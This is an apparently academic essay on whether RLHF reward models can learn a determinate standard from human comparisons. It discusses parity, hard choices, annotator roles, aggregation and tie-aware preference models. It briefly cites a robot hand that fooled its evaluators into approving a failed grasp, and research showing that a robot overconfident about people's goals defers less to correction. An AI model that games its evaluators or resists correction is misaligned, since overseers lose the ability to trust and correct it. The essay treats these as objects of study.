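*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues for a standard other than preference, but bases it on the system's job. A system with a narrow job should meet criteria specific to its task, context or role, while a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. All the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these standards.

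Part of their case is that "preference" is a thin concept. To say that someone prefers one option is to say that they rank it above another, but not why, and the ranking may reflect a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement. Concepts such as helpfulness, humour and health are thick, because they describe something as well as evaluate it. To decide whether an act was helpful, someone has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and judge whether the act contributed to it. A developer who knows only that annotators preferred one response to another has little idea how they would judge a new case.

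They also complain that current methods mix up judgements about a particular norm with preferences all things considered. The 55% in the table similarly combines judgements of accuracy with judgements of kindness, and is presented as a preference. They consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks and for settings where people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

A role can fix the standard of comparison, as the noun does in Geach's account. A is the better answer if the system's job is to check the facts in hospital leaflets, but B has a stronger claim if the job is to keep worried relatives company. Even then, a good companion might refuse to mislead. Established roles often come with norms that go beyond either quality alone. Doctors learn to ask how much someone wants to know before they give a prognosis, and by that standard both answers are flawed, because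 neither includes that question.

The difficulty is greatest for the general-purpose assistant, the role most reward models serve. People have had only a few years to think about what makes a good AI assistant, compared with centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor. "A good assistant would strike the right balance between accuracy and kindness" is true but too vague to use for choosing between two answers. Until the stakeholders agree on something more specific, the role narrows the choice of standards but doesn't determine whether A or B ranks higher.

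Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also differ from Chang about where the standard comes from. Chang distinguishes values from preferences and wants machines to process facts about values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system should meet a standard that people have negotiated. That standard exists before the annotators start work, but it depends on the negotiation, so the better of two answers might have been the worse one if the stakeholders had agreed on a different standard.

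### Considerations that nobody can list

Critics of both proposals can object that nobody could list everything relevant to a good answer in advance. For example, a designer who has thought of accuracy and kindness may not have thought of a man who asks about his father's cancer because he hopes to inherit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point that the possible uses and outputs of general-purpose models are impossible to enumerate.

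The objection is strong against the view that designers must first write down the whole standard, but much weaker against the claim that a covering value must exist. In her thesis, Chang points out that philosophical talent consists of originality, clarity, insight and other qualities, that each of these has further parts, and that the analysis may never end. An appointment committee couldn't list them all, but it can still compare two candidates' philosophical talent, and its members can recognise a relevant quality that they hadn't thought of until they read a candidate's work.

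A general-purpose system raises a further difficulty because what matters can change from one prompt to the next. Wit matters a lot in a goldfish poem but very little in a prognosis. Helpfulness could then be another placeholder, whose content depends entirely on the prompt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would disagree, because on their account being helpful always means serving the other person's goals, even though what serves them varies. A reward model can be trained without settling this, since the two outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt and the covering value can differ between prompts. However, the same network scores the answers to every prompt, so learning to reward wit in poems could affect its scores for medical advice.

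Chang's own theory of value also makes it hard to insist that the standard be complete before anyone compares. She argues in the thesis that comparisons partly determine what a value is. If historical knowledge counted for more than originality when people compared philosophers, they would be comparing them for something other than philosophical talent. But which comparison people are making also depends on the value, so neither comes first.

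Some comparisons can therefore help the designer fix the standard instead of just applying it. By ruling that the stiff but accurate answer beats the herbal tea answer, the designer settles part of what a good reply to the son would be. Annotators who then compare A with B have some guidance, although it may not be enough for them to choose.

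## The view that comparing and aggregating settle the standard

If a ruling on the herbal tea answer can settle part of the standard for answering the frightened son, further comparisons might settle much of the rest. On this view, judging cases one at a time, or combining many people's judgements, helps create the standard that the scores are supposed to match, so nobody needs a complete standard before the comparisons start.

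This view could be true of individuals without being true of groups. A single annotator may work out how much accuracy matters relative to kindness by going through cases. If the members of a group still disagree after doing so, they need some procedure for combining their choices into one ranking. Developers train reward models on the pooled choices of many annotators, so a defence of the view for these models has to apply to groups too.

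### Making a scale by deliberating

In an essay for the 1997 volume that Chang edited, Elijah Millgram argues that deliberation makes conflicting ends comparable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it. By deliberating, people develop a coherent idea of what matters, and they can then judge which of two considerations is more important and by how much. Philosophers often assume instead that people must already be able to compare conflicting ends to choose rationally between them.

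Millgram suggests that people learn what matters through experience, and also that they construct a conception of it from their desires, ends, preferences and reflexes. One objection is that if experience can teach someone how two values compare, the values seem to have been comparable all along. Another is that experience seems to have no part in an answer that people construct. Millgram replies to both with the example of a painter whose picture does not copy any existing image. The painter still draws on experience and can still get things wrong.

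*Commensurability in Perspective* (Millgram, 2005) compares complete commensurability of ends to a picture drawn in single-point perspective. In such a picture, there is always a definite answer to how many times larger one object is than another. If ends were completely commensurable, there would likewise always be a definite answer to how many times more important one end is than another. A reward model gives every output a number, so its scores always look as if they lie on a common scale, but this isn't evidence that the annotators had such a scale in mind.

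If Millgram is right, the order of an annotator's choices matters. Suppose someone comparing answers to medical questions picks the accurate answer over the kind one in 30% of the first hundred comparisons. After reading many such answers, they come to care more about accuracy and pick the accurate one in 80% of the next hundred. The average is 55%, a narrow lead for the accurate answer. The usual loss weights all the choices equally, although the annotator might now disown the early ones. A developer who thinks that deliberation creates the standard has a reason to discard the early choices or ask the annotator to redo them.

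### Comparisons that serve a purpose

Anderson holds that to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and that people value different things in different ways. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks that when comparing the overall worth of two goods would serve no practical purpose, the claim that one is better is neither true nor false. For example, ranking every work of art by its intrinsic merit would be pointless. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what they owe to each person, without trying to rank the two relationships.

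Chang objects that people sometimes have to compare goods of the kind Anderson has in mind, and that they can rarely leave the choice to whim. She also denies that two goods must share some property to be comparable.

A reward model resembles the universal ranking that Anderson calls foolish in that it scores poems and prognoses with the same network, but its training data never rank a poem against a prognosis. Choosing between two answers to the son has a practical function, since he needs a reply, so Anderson's account allows that comparison. Her account also limits how much comparing can create, because the purpose must exist first and determines which comparisons make sense.

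Anderson also offers some support for the group version. In a 1990 article, she and Richard Pildes warned against treating a society's choice as a combination of preferences its members have already ordered. They argued that individuals need to take part in democratic institutions to order their preferences for collective choices rationally. Most annotators work alone, judging pairs without any such participation, and a developer combines the results. If Pildes and Anderson are right, pooling these judgments leaves out the part of the process that would have ordered each person's preferences.

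### Learning values or defining them

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses two questions to explain the difference between learning a value and defining it. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched that much space, but most people assume that there either is a teapot or isn't. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. Everyone knows the relevant facts, so whether Argentina won, or won properly, depends on how much "won" refers to following the rules and how much to the official result.

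Researchers who work on value learning often say that people have a true reward function, R, and offer a procedure, P, for finding it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they have described only P. They would need a separate argument to show that R exists independently of P, and they rarely give one. What they call learning therefore amounts to defining human values as whatever P produces.

The distinction affects how a developer responds to an odd result. A developer who believes in R will treat the result as an error and try to bring P closer to R. Armstrong thinks the developer should instead ask whether P is a good definition of human values for the purpose at hand. He thinks this is the better question even if moral realists are right and there is a true R, because nobody has defined R well enough to tell whether a procedure is getting closer to it.

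The order of the two cancer answers depended on the mix of annotators, which shows how P can define the standard. A developer who chooses the wording of the question, the mix of annotators and the rule for combining their choices also determines the order. Calling that order a discovery would require a reason to think one mix was correct.

Armstrong's argument shows that the existence of R needs a defence, not that R never exists. The consistency of Thurstone's nationality scale is some evidence that a procedure can find something stable. It is weaker evidence that the stable thing is what people value, since shared prejudices can be stable too.

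### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a procedure learns a standard or defines one also depends on what its annotators are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts, including what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, in which case designers have reason to follow their choices because of who they are, not because they are likely to be right.

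These roles call for different annotators and different checks, and they also imply different ideas of what a mistaken label is, where a label is the record of an annotator's choice:

| Role | A label is mistaken if | Whom to choose | How to check labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | the designers would have chosen differently | people likely to choose as the designers would | compare them with the designers' own labels and with one another | the majority's choice is usually enough |
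| Evidence of a fact | it gets the fact wrong | people with relevant knowledge | see whether annotators agree | the majority's choice is usually enough |
| Evidence of a community's views | it misreports the views it is meant to reveal | a representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | use neither test, because disagreement may be real | keep the percentages |
| Authority | it isn't a reasonable answer to the question | a random, representative group | use neither test, because the group sets the standard | by a fair rule, with majority rule as a starting point |

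Annotators might be asked whether a joke is offensive. If their role is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. If the annotators are a sample of the community, a minority who find the joke offensive have made no mistake, and a developer who deletes their labels destroys data. If the group has the authority to decide, its decision stands even when the designers think it unwise, as long as it is still recognisably a decision about offensiveness.

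The case for going by the majority on factual questions comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 11 annotators has a 60% chance of being right about whether a dose of medicine is safe, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and larger groups are right more often. But if each has only a 40% chance, because laypeople tend to get the question wrong, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Adding annotators then makes the majority even less likely to be right, so annotators' knowledge matters more than their number on factual questions.

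How developers combine the labels also changes the scores. Suppose seven annotators in ten choose A over B. If the training data include all ten choices, the Bradley–Terry model scores A about 0.85 higher than B. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the data contain no choice of B, so widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss on that pair. Discarding the minority's choices may be harmless when three annotators misread a dosage, but when three in ten find a joke offensive, it removes the information the developer wanted to measure.

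Coyne finds each role in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In an early RLHF paper from 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as evidence. For authority, he cites jury learning, in which a developer decides which groups of annotators should determine a classifier's verdict, and in what proportions.

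Only the authority role clearly fits the view that the procedure settles the standard. Annotators can provide evidence only if there is a fact for it to be about, and they can extend the designers' judgement only if the designers have made one. The designers may never have thought about how to weigh neat rhyme against wit in a poem about a goldfish, for example. An annotator who tries to guess their verdict then has no verdict to guess, and if the designers accept the label, they adopt the annotator's guess as their policy.

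### Pipelines that pull in two directions

Suppose a developer recruits 100 representative people to decide whether the joke is offensive, and 60 think it is. The designers, who think it harmless, screen out annotators who often disagree with them. This removes 45 of the 60 and none of the other 40. Of the 55 who remain, 15 (27%) find the joke offensive. That figure matches neither the public's opinion (60%) nor the designers', and collecting more data the same way would not bring it closer to either.

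Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat. He thinks authority always conflicts with extending the designers' judgement, because screening and correcting annotators removes the independence that their authority requires. Evidence and extension usually conflict too, since they aim at different standards, unless the designer simply wants annotators to find the truth or report what the community thinks. Evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be right and because the jurors were drawn at random.

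Conflicts can also arise when the instructions leave the role unclear. One annotator tries to follow company policy, another reports a personal opinion, and a third predicts what most people would say. The combined labels are then a mix of answers to different questions, even if each person worked carefully. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He also warns that a company might advertise its annotators as independent while quietly keeping control, making it appear that they are responsible for harmful outputs.

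Coyne would separate the qualities that developers want and give each its own pipeline. Designers could settle questions of tone themselves, people with relevant knowledge could check medical dosages, a sample of the community could report what offends it, and a representative body could decide how the system handles political controversies. As with Chang's small systems, someone still has to decide how much each quality should count. Coyne acknowledges this and says that designers must also ask which role should settle the weighting. That tells them whom to consult but not how much weight to give each quality, so the procedure may have to set the standard here.

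### Asking which value is wiser

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure in which people compare values instead of answers. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should respond to a particular person, such as someone seeking advice about an abortion, and helps the participant describe the value behind their view. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in that context. Their judgements form a graph with arrows from less wise values to wiser ones, and developers can use the values ranked wisest to guide the system.

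They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not been judged the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

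The abortion result is more interesting, because a plain poll would have given those women no more weight than anyone else. In Coyne's terms, it looks like evidence, with participants recognising that someone else knew more. But it might also be the group's decision about whose experience should count, and the graph would look the same in both cases. The high approval figures show that people accepted the process. That matters for authority, but it does little to show that the winning values were wiser, and it doesn't show whether people outside the sample would accept them.

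The procedure also partly depends on a prior standard. Participants compare values by how wise they are, so "wisdom in this context" is the covering value, and the comparisons only fill in what it means. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), to which all three researchers later contributed, draws a similar conclusion about comparisons in general, noting that a designer could ask for infinitely many of them. To find out whether someone values integrity, the designer might ask about telling the truth when it would be kinder to lie, or about keeping a promise under pressure. Choosing those questions already requires some idea of what integrity is. A defender of the view can reply that this idea may be rough and that the answers may change it, but the comparisons can't settle how much keeping promises matters if nobody asks about it.

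### Whether the procedure can be wrong

If comparing and aggregating define the target, it seems that the procedure can't get it wrong. The resulting scores are correct by definition, even if the annotators' judgment was impaired. OpenAI's robot hand would then have succeeded at grasping the object as soon as the evaluators were fooled into approving it, but the researchers obviously didn't see it that way.

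One reply is to define the target as what the procedure would produce under good conditions, for example with attentive annotators who could see the object from every side. An actual run could then miss the target, and so could a trained network, since it learns from limited data and may not match even the annotators' own choices. But it is hard to say which conditions are good. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem against economists who correct people's preferences for mistakes or missing information. Deciding what counts as full information or a distorting influence is itself a judgement about value, and the preferences don't supply it. If designers supply it, part of the standard comes before the comparisons.

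Another reply is that someone can have final authority and still be wrong. The referee's decision settled the official result in 1986, but people can still say that he missed a handball, because football has rules that he didn't make. Similarly, Coyne lets annotators who have authority decide what counts as harmful, but only within the range of reasonable views of harm. Millgram's painter has similar limits. These replies make mistakes possible, but only by giving up the claim that comparisons settle the whole standard. The herbal tea answer would be worse than the accurate one whatever a panel decided, but the panel's decision might be all that determines whether the accurate answer is better than the kind one.

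Outside those limits, people can still criticise the procedure as a choice of definition, as Armstrong suggests. Defining "good advice" as whatever tired contractors prefer after a few seconds' reading would be a bad choice even if no true reward function existed. The criticism would be that the definition poorly serves people who ask for advice, and the contractors' clicks can't settle whether that is true.

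### Who has the standing to decide

Even a well-designed procedure may give the decision to the wrong people. A company pays a small group by the hour or the task and uses their choices to shape what a system tells millions of strangers. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that RLHF does not provide adequate grounds for believing that morally controversial outputs are right, or the political legitimacy to impose them on people who reasonably disagree. They make the same complaint about crowdsourcing and constitutional AI, according to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a 2025 notice from their research group, MINT. Hiring more people or replacing them with written principles would therefore not be enough.

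Coyne agrees that being hired by a company does not give a lone annotator authority. He thinks a group could acquire some if its members were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their choices. Such a group would resemble a small legislature chosen by lot, which some political philosophers defend for real parliaments. In a variant of constitutional AI called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside body chooses the principles and an AI system applies them.

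Most annotation comes from groups that are far from representative. Coyne notes that the cost of annotation and the reliance on crowdworkers have left few suitably representative datasets. Even the 500 participants in the trial of Moral Graph Elicitation represented only Americans, while people in many countries use the same AI systems. Members of a representative sample also have no chance to argue with one another, which Pildes and Anderson would regard as a serious loss.

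Defenders can limit the claim to matters of style, such as whether a poem about a goldfish should rhyme neatly. These don't require a legislature, and Coyne thinks companies are entitled to make those decisions themselves. The objection is strongest where people reasonably disagree about morals or politics. In those cases, designers who lack a representative body may do better to admit that annotators are extending the company's judgement, because it is then clear whom to blame.

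The objection is also more about what ought to guide a system than about what its scores measure. The loss function doesn't depend on who made the comparisons, so an unrepresentative group of contractors can determine the fitted target as fully as a parliament could. But the contractors can't give the son, or anyone else, a reason to accept their ranking when he disagrees with it. He could have a reason to accept the ranking of a group with real authority, even if the group didn't claim to have found the better answer, much as people accept the result of a vote they lost.

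## The view that hard choices leave nothing determinate to learn

Some philosophers think that in many pairs, neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good. If the two goldfish poems are such a pair, an annotator who picks one isn't reporting which is better, because neither is. A reward model would then be wrong whether it scored one poem above the other or gave both the same score.

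### When a small improvement changes nothing

The main reason to believe in such pairs is the small-improvement argument. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Ruth Chang's version, in which someone chooses between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely on taste. The chooser has sampled both and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, anything that made the pie a little tastier would put it ahead. The chooser does like the pie better with whipped cream, but still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. In general terms:

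1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, although neither is better.

All these comparisons have to use the same covering value, such as tastiness. With the goldfish poems, the improvement might be a better word in the last couplet of the neatly rhymed poem. Almost anyone would prefer the improved version to the original, but a reader torn between neat rhyme and wit will probably still be torn.

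Goodman points out that a hard choice can be minor, such as whether to holiday in Italy or Ethiopia, and that a big decision, such as marrying someone, can be easy. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses a more serious case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother. A slightly better chance of being useful in the war would not have settled the matter for him.

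### Why neither option seems better

One explanation is that one option is better but the chooser can't tell which. Philosophers called epistemicists explain all hard choices this way. They reject the first step of the argument because they think the chooser knows only that neither option seems better. Goodman's test is whether the choice would still be hard for someone who knew everything relevant. Choosing between two shares would be easy for an investor who knew next year's prices. Chang thinks the choice of dessert would still be hard, since people who have just tasted both have authority on which tastes better to them.

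An epistemicist can reply that people are sometimes unsure of their own tastes. But the chooser notices that cream improves the pie, so their uncertainty about pie and sorbet would have to be larger than the difference the cream makes. Uncertainty that large is hard to believe when someone has just eaten both desserts, though it is much more plausible when they are comparing two answers about chemotherapy.

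The philosopher John Broome attributes hard choices to vagueness. A man may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and another half centimetre won't change that. Similarly, the meaning of "better poem" may not specify how much wit counts against rhyme. It is then neither true nor false that the rhyming poem is better, and changing one word doesn't settle the question.

In the 1997 volume that Chang edited, Broome considers a series of ever better versions of one thing, each compared with the same rival. The worst versions are clearly worse than the rival and the best are clearly better. The hard cases lie in between, and it seems vague where they end. Suppose it were plainly false in these cases that either thing was better. Near the upper end, it would still be plainly false that the rival was better, but no longer plainly false that the improved version was. Broome thinks this contrast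 is enough to make the improved version better, which would give the hard cases a sharp boundary. He therefore concludes that they are vague throughout, though his opponents can deny that the contrast is enough.

If A and B are incomparable, no positive relation of value holds between them. Things that lack a common unit can still be comparable. Goodman notes that nobody can say pie is 2.4 times as tasty as sorbet, but people regularly rank things they can't measure. Chang objects that incomparability would leave no basis for a rational choice, although people facing hard choices sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option.

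She also argues from small steps. A dreadful rhyming poem is clearly worse than the witty one, so the two are comparable. If changing one word can't make comparable poems incomparable, then improving the dreadful poem word by word will produce a good poem that is still comparable with the witty one. But similar reasoning seems to lead to the false conclusion that nobody can go bald by losing one hair at a time.

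Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Two things on a par are comparable and, in her phrase, in the same neighbourhood of value, but they differ in kind. Unlike equality, parity can hold between the witty poem and both the original and corrected poems, even though the corrected poem is better than the original.

Chang's *Human in the Loop!* distinguishes parity in practice from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness by whether someone may decide by tossing a coin. She thinks the relation between the options always permits a toss in the other three cases, but never when the options are on a par. Wang disagrees about minor choices. Picking arbitrarily seems wrong for Sartre's student but appropriate for someone choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if both choices have the same structure. If Wang is right,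 whether a coin toss is permissible doesn't distinguish parity from the other three.

For someone training a reward model, ignorance is the most hopeful explanation of hard choices, because there is still an order to discover. Vagueness, incomparability and parity all rule out a complete ranking. It could still be a definite fact that two poems are on a par, but a pair of scores can't represent that fact.

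### Four ways to get an even split

Suppose 100 annotators compare the neatly rhymed poem, A, with the witty one, B, and 50 choose each. They may all find the poems equally good. They may all find them on a par and pick arbitrarily. One poem may be better by a standard they all share, although none of them can tell which. Or half may firmly prefer neat rhyme and the other half wit. The Bradley–Terry model gives A and B the same score in all four cases, because the odds are 1 to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

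A developer could learn more by correcting the clumsy word in A, which everyone agrees is an improvement, and by repeating the original question to the same people. If annotators behave consistently and make any arbitrary choices independently each time, the results would be:

| Situation | A over B | A+ over B | Annotators repeating their choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds them equally good | 50% | 100% | 50% |
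| Everyone finds them on a par | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One is better, but everyone has to guess which | 50% | 50%, or more if the correction breaks the tie | 50% |
| Two camps firmly disagree | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The correction identifies the annotators who found the poems equally good, because it gives them a reason to choose A+. It doesn't affect people who find the poems on a par, or the two camps if they feel strongly enough about rhyme and wit, so the totals look the same whether annotators are split into camps or find the poems on a par. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases, because camp members repeat their choices, while people who picked arbitrarily often switch.

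Ignorance is harder to separate from parity, because annotators who are guessing which poem is better may keep guessing after a word is corrected, or they may choose the corrected poem. More information would help separate the two, since parity would remain however much the annotators knew. If the pair were two medical answers giving different doses, for example, a pharmacist could say which dose was right, and the annotators would no longer have to guess.

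Repeated choices can also mislead. Someone may find the poems on a par, choose the witty one, and decide on reflection to care more about wit. That person will choose it again next week and look like someone who has always preferred wit. Wang makes a similar point about choosing Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it through deliberation, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

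Comparing all three poems would at least show a problem with the scores. Suppose annotators choose A+ over A 90% of the time but split evenly when they compare either version with B. With equal data on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B halfway between the two versions. The model then predicts that annotators choose A+ over A 76% of the time, A+ over B 64% of the time, and B over A 64% of the time. It understates the preference for A+ over A and predicts two preferences that the annotators don't have. More data would not help, since no set of three scores can fit these choices. However, two camps with firm, opposite views of B could produce the same figures, so the poor fit would not prove that anyone found the poems on a par.

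### What hard choices mean for reward learning

Reinforcement learning rests on what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number. Goodman uses parity to argue that this hypothesis fails whenever someone faces a hard choice, and that people don't have the reward functions that reward-learning methods are designed to learn.

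He adds that a rational person's preferences may not be settled until the moment of choice. His evidence includes work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people can give systematically different answers when they choose between options than when they price them.

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raised a related question after a talk by Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. Christian had described the backflip experiment, in which people already had a fair idea of what they wanted to see. Paul asked about RLHF in cases where human preferences have not yet formed. Her work on transformative experience discusses choices such as whether to have a child, which may change what the parent wants in ways nobody can predict. A system that advises someone on such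 a choice may help create the preference that it then records as evidence of good advice.

Goodman concludes more than his argument supports. Even if some pairs are on a par, people can rank many others, and he accepts that the standard model may describe many choices accurately. His better point is that nobody can tell in advance which choices will be hard, so developers can't set the hard ones aside and use a reward model for the rest.

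Wang complains that Goodman and Chang don't say which kinds of AI they mean or what exactly goes wrong when a system fails to recognise a hard choice. Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal, which includes both parity and incomparability. Systems that maximise a single reward can't identify such pairs, because they are designed to treat any two options as either ordered or equal.

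Pareto optimisation, which keeps every option that can't be improved in one respect without becoming worse in another, doesn't solve the problem either. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both pass this test, but the choice between them is not hard. A developer also can't identify hard choices by measuring how evenly a system divides its probabilities between two options, since uncertainty and equally good options produce even splits too.

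Wang thinks the same difficulty blocks Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to replace preferences with the standards of a role. A good assistant should be both accurate and kind, but those standards may leave two answers incommensurable. Fixing the standards beforehand therefore doesn't guarantee that annotators will have a ranking to report.

Forced choices could also affect whether a system lets people correct it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study this in an assistance game, where a robot learns a person's goals. When the robot has the person choose between incomparable options, the person may choose at random and later switch. The robot then treats the person as only partly rational, although the question had no right answer. A robot has less reason to defer to people when it is too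 certain of what they want and models them as choosing badly. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that robots must be able to represent incomplete preferences.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin instead of Chang. Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so Spizzirri argues that no weighting of them can be correct. The data doesn't supply the missing weights, because the same recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding. This is a serious objection to any single formula for combining values, but it doesn't show that every comparison is undetermined. If one poem rhymes better and is funnier than another, and the two are otherwise alike, any sensible weighting ranks it higher.

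### Flagging hard choices and committing to an answer

Chang's proposal that machines pass hard choices to people relies on commitment. She thinks people who commit to an option gain a new reason to choose it. Her example, in Cheng's write-up, is someone deciding whether to spend their life with Tom, Dick or Harry, who are all on a par. By committing to Harry, the person makes him the best partner for them. If they instead drifted into living with Harry without committing to him, he would remain on a par with the others.

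Chang told Cherwell that machines can't exercise this power on anyone's behalf. She compared a machine that settles hard choices to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be good, but the child has lost the chance to decide what kind of person to become. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, her team is building a prototype app that uses large language models to check whether a user faces a hard choice, discuss the values involved and ask what the user might commit to.

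The proposal suits personal decisions better than annotation. A contractor who commits to wit may gain a reason to choose the witty poem, but the user who asked for a poem has made no such commitment. A chatbot could show the user both poems instead. This would be harder with a policy that affects many people. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends parity from one chooser to groups with different interests and unequal power, and treats the resulting choice as political. Two camps of annotators may firmly disagree without any annotator facing a hard choice, but a developer who has to serve both camps could face one.

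Wang also doubts that people can always step in. A self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed control to the driver at every hard choice. It could choose at random, but it couldn't resolve the choice as a person might, by reconsidering its own priorities. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. Systems that can modify their rewards do so within limits people designed, and removing those limits could let a system adopt goals nobody wanted.

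### Letting annotators report more than a choice

A simpler remedy is to let annotators say that they can't choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967. It adds a number θ, which is at least 1 and measures how readily people declare ties:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B)))

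Swapping A and B gives the probability that people choose B, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When θ is 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose A's true score is 1.10 above B's and θ is 2. People then choose A 60% of the time, choose B 14% of the time and declare a tie 26% of the time. If the interface doesn't allow ties and people split them evenly, A receives 73% of the choices. The ordinary model then puts the gap at 0.99 instead of 1.10. Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices always shrink the measured gap if people break ties at random. The error can't exceed about 0.22 when θ is 2, but it can be larger when θ is higher and ties are more common.

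A tie option therefore recovers strength of preference better, but it doesn't identify parity. The model treats ties as a sign that two scores are close. If people declare ties between B and both A and A+ but still prefer A+ to A, the model can fit this by scoring B midway between A and A+. This ranks B above A and below A+, although nobody expressed either preference. But if people usually choose A+ over A, and usually choose a further improvement, A++, over A+, the model can't also predict that they will usually declare ties between B and both A and A++. Because human datasets with ties are scarce, Liu and colleagues had language models label the ties in their training data, so their experiments don't show how people would use the option.

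Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, allow four answers: A, B, indifferent and conflicted. Their model adds up the support for each option separately. A reader's love of rhyme might give the neat poem a support of 0.40, while the same reader's love of wit gives the other poem 0.45. Two almost identical poems might have 0.01 and 0.06. The difference is 0.05 for both pairs, but the total is 0.85 for the first pair and 0.07 for the second.

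The model classifies a small total as indifference and a large total with a relatively small difference as conflict. If the corrected word raises the neat poem's support from 0.40 to 0.50, that poem moves slightly ahead, but the reader can still be conflicted. The model can therefore represent the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case that keeps only the difference and treats all indecision as noise.

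There is some evidence that people experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or admitting difficulty, in 18 of the interviews. One participant, choosing between ten more years of life for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without dependents, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

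But hedging and changing one's mind can also be signs of uncertainty. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably tell incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference, because the distinction takes careful conceptual work. Philosophers could label the data, but they would hardly represent the public. Flanigan and Si have a partial answer. In their simulations, letting people report indecision could greatly speed up learning, even when a single answer covered both conflict and indifference. Annotators could give that answer without philosophical training. The developer would learn where people struggle to choose, but not whether one of the options is better.

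### Several reward functions at once

Wang also sketches a system with several reward functions instead of one. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. Each reward function weighs the objectives in one permissible way, and the system counts an option as better only if every function ranks it higher.

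Suppose the neat poem scores 9 for rhyme and 4 for wit, and the witty poem has these figures reversed. One function gives rhyme 60% of the weight and the other gives it 40%:

| Poem | Rhyme counts 60% | Rhyme counts 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Neat | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Neat, with a better word (rhyme 9.5) | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Neat, and much funnier (wit 7) | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Witty | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The functions rank the neat and witty poems differently, and still do after the better word is substituted, although both rank the corrected poem above the original. Both also rank the much funnier version above all the others. The result is a partial order, which ranks the clear pairs and leaves the hard ones unranked.

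Wang has proposed this idea but not tested it. The biggest difficulty is deciding which weights are permissible. Choices alone can't settle this, since a developer could infer the same two functions from two camps with fixed tastes as from one reader who finds both weightings reasonable. The limits of the permissible range may also be vague. If 40% and 60% are permissible weights for rhyme, it is hard to see why 61% would not be, which again raises Broome's question about where hard cases end.

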